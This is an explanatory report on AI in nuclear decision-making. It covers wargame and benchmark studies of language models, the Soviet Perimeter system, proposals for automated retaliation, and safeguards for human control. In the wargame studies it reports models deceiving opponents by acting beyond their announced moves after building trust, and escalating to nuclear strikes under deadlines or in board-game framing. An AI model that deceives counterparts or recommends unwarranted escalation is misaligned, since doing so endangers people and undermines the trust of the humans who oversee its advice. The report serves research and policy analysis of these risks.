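Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Excluding games in which a model played itself, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one, while Claude won all six without a deadline but only two of six with one.

GPT-5.2 won by escalating. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, and the share of games in which it reached the level of limited nuclear use rose from 17 to 100 percent. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

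If deadlines had no effect, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of all six of GPT-5.2's wins falling in the eight deadline games. But those games also had different scenarios, which could have caused the difference. One briefing said that failing to attack first meant "certain destruction", and another told a threatened government that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

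The result still shows that testing a model before using it can miss how it behaves under time pressure. GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained to a tester who ran only the games without deadlines, but a real warning of attack leaves only minutes to respond.

### What the models wrote about deception and credibility

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. Between 200 and 500 on the escalation scale, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Across all levels, GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75 percent of the time and Gemini's 50 percent.

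The models often wrote about their reputations. Gemini wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." However, the briefing had already described Beta's leader as unpredictable and cunning, and Claude wrote something similar when it played Beta. Payne replies that each model kept its own style of play whichever state it led.

A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing, so they could not simply invent a justification afterwards. Even so, in games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and then did little about it. It also called its strikes "strictly limited to military targets" when it chose the action at 725, which an accident then turned into all-out war. In both cases, a planner who read only the stated reasons could have misjudged what would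 happen.

Opponents rarely backed down after nuclear threats. They de-escalated 25 percent of the time after actions at the nuclear level. After actions at 450 or above, they did so 18 percent of the time according to the main text and 14 percent according to an appendix. Showing that the threats failed would also require knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had made a nuclear threat.

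Payne also suggests that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the difference could come from the models or the scenario.

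### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested more models on simpler tasks. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, each requiring a single recommendation. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 cover three questions, with 25 scenarios each: whether to cooperate with an arms control agreement, how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons.

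The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by putting different real states in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences that changed the framing. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 380,560 responses. The American models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The Chinese models were DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3.

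The benchmark's scores show how often a model chose each option, with every scenario weighted equally. There are no correct answers. The main score for escalation is the share of responses that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these responses recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude never did. Gemini was the most likely both to recommend no escalation (58 percent) and to recommend nuclear use (1.9 percent).

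Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM refused in 72 percent of arms control responses, while ERNIE cooperated in 59 percent. The models agreed most about seeking nuclear weapons, which each advised against at least 99 percent of the time.

The answer choices may have inflated the number of refusals on arms control, because they offered only cooperation or no cooperation. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

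The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. DeepSeek mixed the two on 42 percent of prompts and Gemini on 13 percent.

The country affected the share of nuclear recommendations more than the added sentences did. Averaged over the eight models, this share was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. Sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The differences between countries may reflect real nuclear doctrines or biases in the training data, and the benchmark cannot show which.

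### The comparison with human experts

Neither study compared the models with people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). In the game, an American aircraft carrier group encounters Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an American AI weapon then misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The players had no nuclear options.

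GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not uniformly more aggressive.

The models also simulated discussions among team members. The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions.

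Tests of later models confirm two of these findings. The models still differ from one another, significantly so in 27 of the 28 pairings on the benchmark's escalation questions, and their choices still depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. The later studies had no human comparison group, so they cannot show whether models are still more aggressive than experts in some ways. They also did not repeat the test with pacifists and sociopaths. Payne found that each model kept its style whichever leader it played, which is broadly consistent with the earlier result of that test, but he did not change a leader's personality while keeping the state the same.

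Human wargames are an imperfect standard too, since the players know that nobody will die. Comparing a model's choices with those of human experts would still show whether it differs from the advisers it might assist. Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their scenarios, but warn that this would require a wide range of experts because they disagree sharply.

### How much the wording and rules matter

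*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed state against an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching always won. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. This framing could itself affect the answers, because a wargame's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement it involves (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025).

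In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so a launch was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and never with a Japanese one. When Touchent added an instruction for the model to write all its analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Four of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every language and version.

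Small changes to a model's prompt or settings can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before each decision, cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Over ten simulations, the number of nuclear actions fell from about six to none. Making the model's choice of words less random cut the score by up to 48 percent. But the study did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and a model that always surrendered would also have scored well.

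GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | A game of up to 40 turns | Level of limited use or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | A game of up to 12 to 20 turns | Level of limited use or above in 100% of games |
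| Touchent | One decision in which launching always wins | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. If two players each independently chose nuclear use in 2 percent of their decisions, about 45 percent of 15-turn games would include it. The rules probably explain much of the rest, since GPT-5.2 launched most often where launching was certain to win. So none of these percentages can be used to estimate how often GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

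### Advisers and planners

A model's inconsistency could cause trouble even if the model only gives advice. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of runs. If two offices each ask it the same question once, there is a 32 percent chance that only one will receive that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat and asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one answer in support. Staff could reduce this problem by running each question many times, changing the wording and the order of the options, and reporting all the answers.

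Planners might also use a model to play an opponent in their own wargames. The benchmark's models recommended nuclear options for North Korea about three times as often as for the United States. If this difference exaggerates North Korea's willingness to make nuclear threats, American planners might prepare for escalation that would not happen. If it is accurate, a correction meant to make the model treat all countries alike would mislead them. To find out which is true, they would have to compare the model's play with what specialists on North Korea expect.

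These experiments measure what a model recommends but not how people respond to the recommendation. Advisers might reject a nuclear threat that a model proposed, or give it too much weight, as people did with wrong advice in the automation bias experiments. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together. In one such study, researchers could give a model's recommendations to half of the expert teams and compare how far teams escalated with and without them.

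## Automatic retaliation and the credibility of threats

Bad advice from a language model can start a war only if a person follows it. A state could go further and build a system that launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, without waiting for the leader's order. The usual reason is defensive, since killing the few people able to order retaliation gains an attacker nothing if the order will go out anyway. Automation might also make an aggressive threat more believable.

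### How Perimeter worked

The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter (also written Perimetr), or "Dead Hand". Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop it, said it lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its links to the General Staff. If the links worked and there was no further sign of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shut down, because someone was presumably still alive to order retaliation. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

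The rockets are the best-documented part of the system. Engineers tested them in flight from 1979 to 1986, and they entered service in January 1985. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) connected the system with a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The first missile presumably broadcast the order that launched the second.

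Insiders contradict each other about whether the system, once switched on, still needed a person to order a launch. In a 1992 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets with "no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the interviewers that his team had designed the sensor trigger, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. In another interview from the study, released by the National Security Archive, General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had built command missiles but rejected full automation because it could cause an accidental nuclear war.

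| Step | Who or what acts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the system on in a crisis | Soviet leadership | Most accounts agree |
| Detecting nuclear explosions | Sensors | Several insiders describe the design, but Surikov says the trigger was never built |
| Checking links to the General Staff | Machine | Yarynich's account |
| Deciding to launch | Officers in a bunker | Most later accounts, but Korobushin said nobody was needed |
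| Broadcasting the order | Command rockets | Flight tests |

Blair wrote in 1993 that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically. Other specialists thought this unlikely but possible, according to The Independent, and Blair later called the system semi-automatic. The accounts conflict less if the sensors informed the officers in the bunker but did not fire the rockets. This is the most likely arrangement, though the evidence is largely memories, some of which interviewers recorded only in notes. Horowitz points out that specialists even disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

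Yarynich saw Perimeter as a protection against hasty decisions. Korobushin said Soviet radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. A leader who feared dying before he could retaliate would have to decide within those minutes. With Perimeter on, he could wait to see whether the warning was true. However, Korobushin said the main aim of the Soviet control system was to launch before enemy missiles landed, so commanders did not rely on Perimeter to let them wait.

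### The American proposal

The United States had command rockets too, but a person had to launch them. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) proposed a more automatic system, arguing that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They quoted an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone detected them.

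Lowther and McGiffin considered three other solutions. The United States could make its land-based missiles mobile and accept having to absorb a first strike. It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. Or it could station weapons close to its rivals, so that they would face the same danger and might agree to arms control. They saw serious drawbacks in all three. Their fourth option was a system in which the president would approve responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct the forces.

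"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'," a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called AI "no panacea" and said that a program could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, as one had learned the board game Go. Its main concern was the shortage of time to respond to an attack, whether or not the United States chose AI as the answer.

Five years later, they described two modes for such a system in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks). Soon after an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Wherever the system used AI, several algorithms of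 different designs would have to agree, or a person would step in.

Lowther and McGiffin say that automatic mode would not give AI decision-making authority, because the president would already have chosen the response. But *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) described their original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. In automatic mode, software would still judge whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled, and those judgements could determine whether a nuclear war began.

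### What could go wrong

RAND treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear war could start. Switching such a system on only in a crisis reduces this risk. Suppose it has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of launching by mistake. The chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 67 percent if it ran continuously for 30 years, compared with about 0.1 percent if it ran only during a ten-day crisis. But the daily risk would probably be higher in a crisis, when jamming or conventional attacks might cut the links to the leadership.

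Lowther and McGiffin's American system would be more exposed to false alarms than Perimeter in one important way, because it would respond to incoming weapons before they exploded. Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so a false satellite warning like the one Petrov received could not have triggered it alone. Lowther and McGiffin would require several algorithms to agree, but this would help only if the algorithms did not share the same flaws.

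A president who chose responses in peacetime would also lose political control. Nobody may have prepared a scenario for an attack by a rebellious commander, or for a call from the enemy explaining that the attack was an accident, and the software would still pick the closest match. Danilevich liked to say that one can plan for 1,000 scenarios but reality will be number 1,001. Lowther and McGiffin concede that presidents may refuse to choose in advance, but point out that presidents do not take part in regular nuclear exercises and would otherwise face the decision unprepared.

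Secrecy creates another problem, because a system cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it. The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States found out anyway and used its own doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. The system they propose would be public, but the more a state revealed about how its system detected attacks, the easier it would be for an enemy to fool or disable that system. A public reminder that such a system exists may not intimidate a rival. In August 2025, after the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand online, President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response.

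Submarines weaken the case for automation most. The United States does not need to respond within six minutes if its submarines can retaliate days later. The submarines still need a valid order, and an attacker might kill the president before he could give one. But a state can solve that problem with successors, alternative command posts or written instructions such as Britain's letters of last resort, all of which leave the decision to people. Danilevich described a similar Soviet solution: a protected reserve of submarines and mobile missiles, with several command centres that could send the order. Soviet planners thought a tenth of their original nuclear force could do unacceptable damage.

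Perimeter could not protect weapons from attack. Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2018 that the system was working and had been improved. But he added that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived.

### Making an aggressive threat believable

A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is fairly believable, but a threat to start a nuclear war over a smaller country is less so, because carrying it out could be suicidal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation could help an aggressor make such a threat believable. They compare automation to a move in the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Pre-delegation and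 public threats also make it harder to back down, but they still leave a person to choose whether to launch, whereas an automated system would launch however catastrophic the result.

An automatic retaliation system can make a threat more credible even if the other side is unsure that the system is on. Suppose NATO thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a Russian leader would order a nuclear strike if NATO intervened in a war, and a 90 percent chance that an active automatic system would launch one. If NATO thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader has activated the system, its estimate of the overall chance of a strike rises from 5 to 22 percent.

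### The experiment with British voters and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm in both versions that he has given the order, and in the second that the system is also on.

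The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the British public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out statements that might have exaggerated the difference between the versions, namely that Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In both studies, each participant read one version. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions, in random order.

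| Effect of automating the threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervened | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Strong opposition to intervening rose from 10.9% to 20% | Up, but not significantly | Support for intervening fell by about 9 points |
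| Estimated risk of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change |

The public found the automated threat more credible. The MPs did not, but they were still more willing to back down when faced with it. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation. Seeing both versions may also have led some MPs to guess what the researchers expected. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a shorter article on the study, does not mention that the public and the MPs differed on credibility.

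The accident figures point to a weakness in automated threats. In the first study, automation raised the estimated chance of a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points if NATO intervened, but it raised the estimated chance of an accidental attack by about 13 points even if NATO did not. On these averages, NATO would have gained no more safety by backing down than it would have under an ordinary threat, though it might gain more if backing down persuaded Putin to switch the system off.

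The confirmation from intelligence agencies removed what might be the greatest doubt in a real crisis, whether Putin was bluffing. Participants also had no allies to consult, no chance to negotiate and no responsibility for the result. Between 42 and 47 percent of the public in the first study still supported intervening. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation can make some people more cautious, but it does not show that NATO would abandon Estonia. It also did not test whether a Russian leader would be willing to activate such a system.

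### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Automation can also leave a weapon without human control after launch. Russia's Poseidon torpedo is nuclear-powered, so it avoids the energy limits of other uncrewed underwater vehicles and might travel for days. Little is publicly known about how Russian officers would control it on the way. Radio contact would be as difficult as with a submarine, and could reveal the torpedo's position. At 100 km/h, it would take 50 hours to travel 5,000 km. If the war ended during that time and no message could reach the torpedo, it might still destroy a city.

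Lowther and McGiffin list Poseidon among the weapons that could disable American command systems before the United States responded. Poseidon would have to start close to the American coast to do that, so it makes more sense as a weapon of retaliation.

Designers of an uncrewed vehicle that patrolled with a nuclear weapon for months would have to decide what it should do if it lost contact. If it attacked only on receiving an order, an enemy could stop it by cutting communications. If it attacked whenever it lost contact for long enough, a broken antenna might start a war. A crewed submarine can also lose contact, but its officers can look for other evidence that their country has been destroyed, and they can refuse to fire.

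### Why leaders want to keep their options

An off switch makes an automated threat less believable, because the other side can hope that the leader will use it at the last moment. But without one, the leader cannot stop a launch even after discovering a mistake. In the Estonia scenario without an off switch, a radar operator's error or a single NATO pilot's actions could cause a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

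Soviet leaders seem to have wanted to keep their options open, even though they publicly threatened to answer a single American nuclear weapon with full nuclear force. Korobushin described this threat as real policy, but Danilevich said it was propaganda and that in a real attack "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". Leaders may find even a simulated launch frightening. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) includes a general's recollection that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button in a 1972 exercise, and checked that it was definitely an exercise.

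Leaders' wish to keep control is a strong reason to doubt that they would automate an aggressive threat, since they would have to give up control while they were still alive to use it. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would automate retaliation after their own deaths, because a ruler who arranged for officers in a bunker to take over only if he were killed would lose no freedom of action while he was alive.

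## Promises and safeguards for human control

Leaders who already want to keep control of their nuclear weapons lose little by promising to do so. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should decide whether to use these weapons. The promises differ in how much of the process they cover, from collecting sensor data to launching a weapon, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a state is keeping them.

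### What nuclear-armed states have promised

France, Britain and the United States made the widest promise in 2022, in a working paper submitted to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, quotes the French and British policy as keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader before any order.

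On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was a political declaration rather than a treaty, and it did not cover anything that shapes the decision.

American law is also narrower than the 2022 paper, because it covers only the steps after the president has decided. In section 1638 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. General Cotton's pledge to the Senate in March 2025 also covered actions that inform the decision, but a later commander can drop that pledge more easily than Congress can change the law.

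India joined these states on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, an Indian member of parliament, told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also said India was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement.

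Australia's representative listed the existing commitments in 2025, naming China, France, Britain and the United States but not Russia. At the same meeting, Russia explained why it opposed a UN resolution on the subject.

### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico began consulting other states on a resolution in July 2025, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight of their nuclear command systems until they eliminate nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. Despite the word "demands", such resolutions do not bind states. Mexico stressed that this one created no new mechanism and did not affect the UN budget.

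The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States was among the opponents in the earlier committee vote of 115 to 8, as were Russia, France, Israel and North Korea, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China and France therefore did not support a text that took note of their own promises.

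In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's representative called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. He also objected to separating nuclear AI from wider questions of strategic stability and wanted the states with nuclear weapons to lead any discussion.

A state can promise that no machine will order a nuclear launch even if it has not settled where ordinary software ends and AI begins. The concern about definitions is still fair. Su and colleagues found that some states may equate human control with a human in the loop, and others with a looser arrangement. The meaning of "nuclear command, control and communications" also varies. In China it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes infrastructure for warning, planning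 and managing forces.

The American motive is less clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the United States as fearing "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", but that objection concerned a broader resolution on military AI. The Assembly adopted the broader resolution by 167 votes to 5. The United States voted against that one too, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. At the meeting before the committee vote, France explained its votes on three other drafts, but not on the one on nuclear command. A vote against the nuclear command resolution is not evidence that a government plans to automate a launch, since nuclear-armed states may simply have disliked other countries setting terms for their command systems.

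Some supporters had reservations too. Australia voted for the resolution as a signal that other countries expect human control and openness about nuclear policy, but it wanted the text to say more about how AI could reduce nuclear risks.

The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026. At a UN conference that December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

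### What a human in the loop covers

A system with a human "in the loop" needs that person's approval before its output takes effect, whereas a system with a human "on the loop" acts unless someone stops it. The difference matters most when communications fail, because if nobody can reach the responsible officer, the first system does nothing and the second goes ahead.

The requirement does not specify who the human must be or what they must know. In most accounts of Perimeter, officers in a bunker made the final decision to launch, so the system could have satisfied the Biden–Xi statement even if the political leadership was dead. A president would also satisfy it by approving a launch within a minute, using a warning, a summary and a list of options that all came from software.

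The table applies the two main promises to four arrangements. Since the governments did not define their terms, this is only one reading.

| Arrangement | Biden–Xi statement | French and British policy |
|---|---|---|
| Software filters the sensor data, and the president decides | Kept | Kept only if people control the filtering |
| Software ranks the options, and the president chooses | Kept | Kept only if people control the ranking |
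| The president chooses a response in advance, and software launches it | Disputed | Probably broken, because software judges whether an attack has begun |
| Software launches without any human choice | Broken | Broken |

None of these promises clearly covers conventional intelligence, although a mistake by a program used in that work could still reach the president. Even under the French and British wording, officials could disagree about whether such a program was "critical" to the decision.

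A person's approval also adds little protection if that person rarely disagrees with the machine. The students in the flight simulator followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions. If officers and leaders followed false warnings as often, requiring their approval would prevent only about one mistaken launch in three. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that such deference can reduce a human in the loop to watching the machine decide, even if the formal rules stay the same.

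Kimball therefore calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. This requirement rules out the simplest automatic launch systems, but states would need additional safeguards to prevent mistakes earlier in the process.

### Which failure each safeguard addresses

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a function, such as launching without an order | Software starts a nuclear war by itself | Wrong warnings, summaries and options |
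| Independent data paths | One fault looks like two confirmations | Faults that affect both paths |
| Tests against rare events | Software fails in unfamiliar conditions | Events that nobody thought to test |
| Stated uncertainty | Officers mistake a guess for a fact | The stated uncertainty may be wrong |
| Operator training | Officers follow bad advice or reject good advice | Missed problems that trigger no alert |
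| Longer decision time | Leaders act before anyone finds an error | Weapons that would not survive the wait |
| Crisis hotline | One side misreads the other's actions | Messages that the other side does not believe |
| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | A malfunction looks like an attack | False claims of malfunction |

A ban works best when it names a function that people can recognise. A ban on software sending launch orders is fairly clear, but a ban on software influencing nuclear decisions would cover even weather forecasts and satellite maps, so officials would have to interpret it more narrowly. A useful ban between these two might cover software that recommends nuclear use, chooses new targets during an attack, or changes who has authority when communications fail.

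Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would be easy to design for a known output, such as a launch message, but much harder for escalation in general, because it would have to predict how a rival would react. For example, it might stop software from targeting a missile base but allow the software to target a radar that, unknown to the attacker, also warned of nuclear missiles.

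A simpler safeguard is to keep decision-support programs off the network that carries launch orders, so that a person has to read a program's output and enter any order separately. This takes time and allows copying errors, but a software fault cannot spread to the launch network by itself. The separation would be hard to combine with the direct links to automated command systems that the Pentagon requested for its space threat software.

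Independent data paths would keep the raw satellite and radar readings visible alongside the software's conclusion. Briefings should also show the sources behind intelligence reports. If three reports depend on the same image, the briefing should present them as three descriptions of one source.

Reporting the software's uncertainty helps officers if the report includes the reason for it. A score of 60 percent could mean that the sensors disagree, or that the training data included no similar track. Officers should examine the sensors in the first case and give the score little weight in the second. Training would have to teach them the difference. It would also need to include exercises in which the software gives no warning of an attack, since training has not reliably reduced errors of omission.

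### The proposed American risk framework

The Federation of American Scientists proposes turning several of these safeguards into a standard assessment that the United States would carry out before using AI in its nuclear forces. The assessment would cover both NC3 and warhead maintenance. Software that models how a warhead ages might leak secrets if poorly secured, but it would not need the same scrutiny as software that advises officers during an attack.

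In the assessment, testers would measure how often a model invents information, using data like that it would handle in service, because public tests may be a poor guide to its performance on secret military data. They would observe how far people defer to the model under realistic conditions. They would also attack the system to see how the software and its operators respond to corrupted data or misleading inputs.

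Four Pentagon bodies and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, would write the standard. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it with Strategic Command. The AI office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates nuclear programmes between the defence and energy departments. The council has no members specialising in AI.

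The plan would make someone responsible for rejecting an unsafe system, and the tests with tired operators would address a problem that laboratory accuracy figures leave out. But it does not set an acceptable error rate. It also lets Strategic Command help write and apply the tests for software that the command may be eager to use. An auditor outside the Pentagon, such as the congressional office that examined NORAD's software in 1981, could reduce this conflict of interest.

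Past false alarms would make a good first test for a new system. Engineers could replay the inputs from four of them, which were caused by test data in 1979, faulty missile counts in 1980, sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995. Failing any of these would be a strong reason to reject the system or restrict its use. A system that passed all four would still need further testing, because developers could have trained it on those cases.

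### Time, hotlines and incident agreements

Kimball also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. In November 1979, officers took almost six minutes to reject a false alarm. A leader with an hour to decide, rather than ten minutes, could wait for ten such checks in succession instead of one. Waiting gives people time to catch errors that nobody predicted, which better software does not. It mainly disadvantages states whose weapons might be destroyed while they wait.

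Hotlines help leaders correct mistakes about each other's intentions. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A leader can use such a link to say that a missile launch was a test or that a drone was out of control. Messages must also reach the people who need them, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

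An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems would settle some of this in advance. It could be modeled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union, which set rules for how warships behaved near each other, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, and provided for regular meetings about incidents. A version for uncrewed vehicles could set minimum distances from missile submarines and warning sites, require each side to report a vehicle that had stopped responding, and provide for joint reviews after incidents.

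A state could falsely call a deliberate probe a malfunction, so any report of a malfunction should come with an action the other side can see. For example, if a state's underwater drone approaches a missile submarine base, the state could recall all its other drones nearby. This would make the claim of an accident more believable, because a state preparing an attack would find those drones useful.

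Kimball urged Trump and Xi to start talks on nuclear risk and AI at their September 2026 summit in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue. The United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, and the next exchange was due by November. Both measures are too new to judge. The channel could help if an uncrewed vehicle or hacking program escaped control, but only if each government's staff could quickly find out what its own systems were doing. The dialogue covers AI in general and is not an agreement on nuclear command.

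Su and colleagues recommend that nuclear-armed states identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, and begin with goals they can reach soon. For example, each state could explain which human action its procedures require before a launch, without describing the software behind its warnings. Su and colleagues suggest using existing forums for these exchanges, including the international summits on responsible military AI.

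### Why rivals cannot easily check software

Arms control inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, expensive and slow to replace, but software has none of these properties. A treaty might ban automatic launch and let inspectors visit a command post with 24 hours' notice. If technicians could replace the banned program in an hour and restore it after the visit, the inspectors would never find it. More frequent visits would not help unless they came with less than an hour's notice, which no nuclear state is likely to accept.

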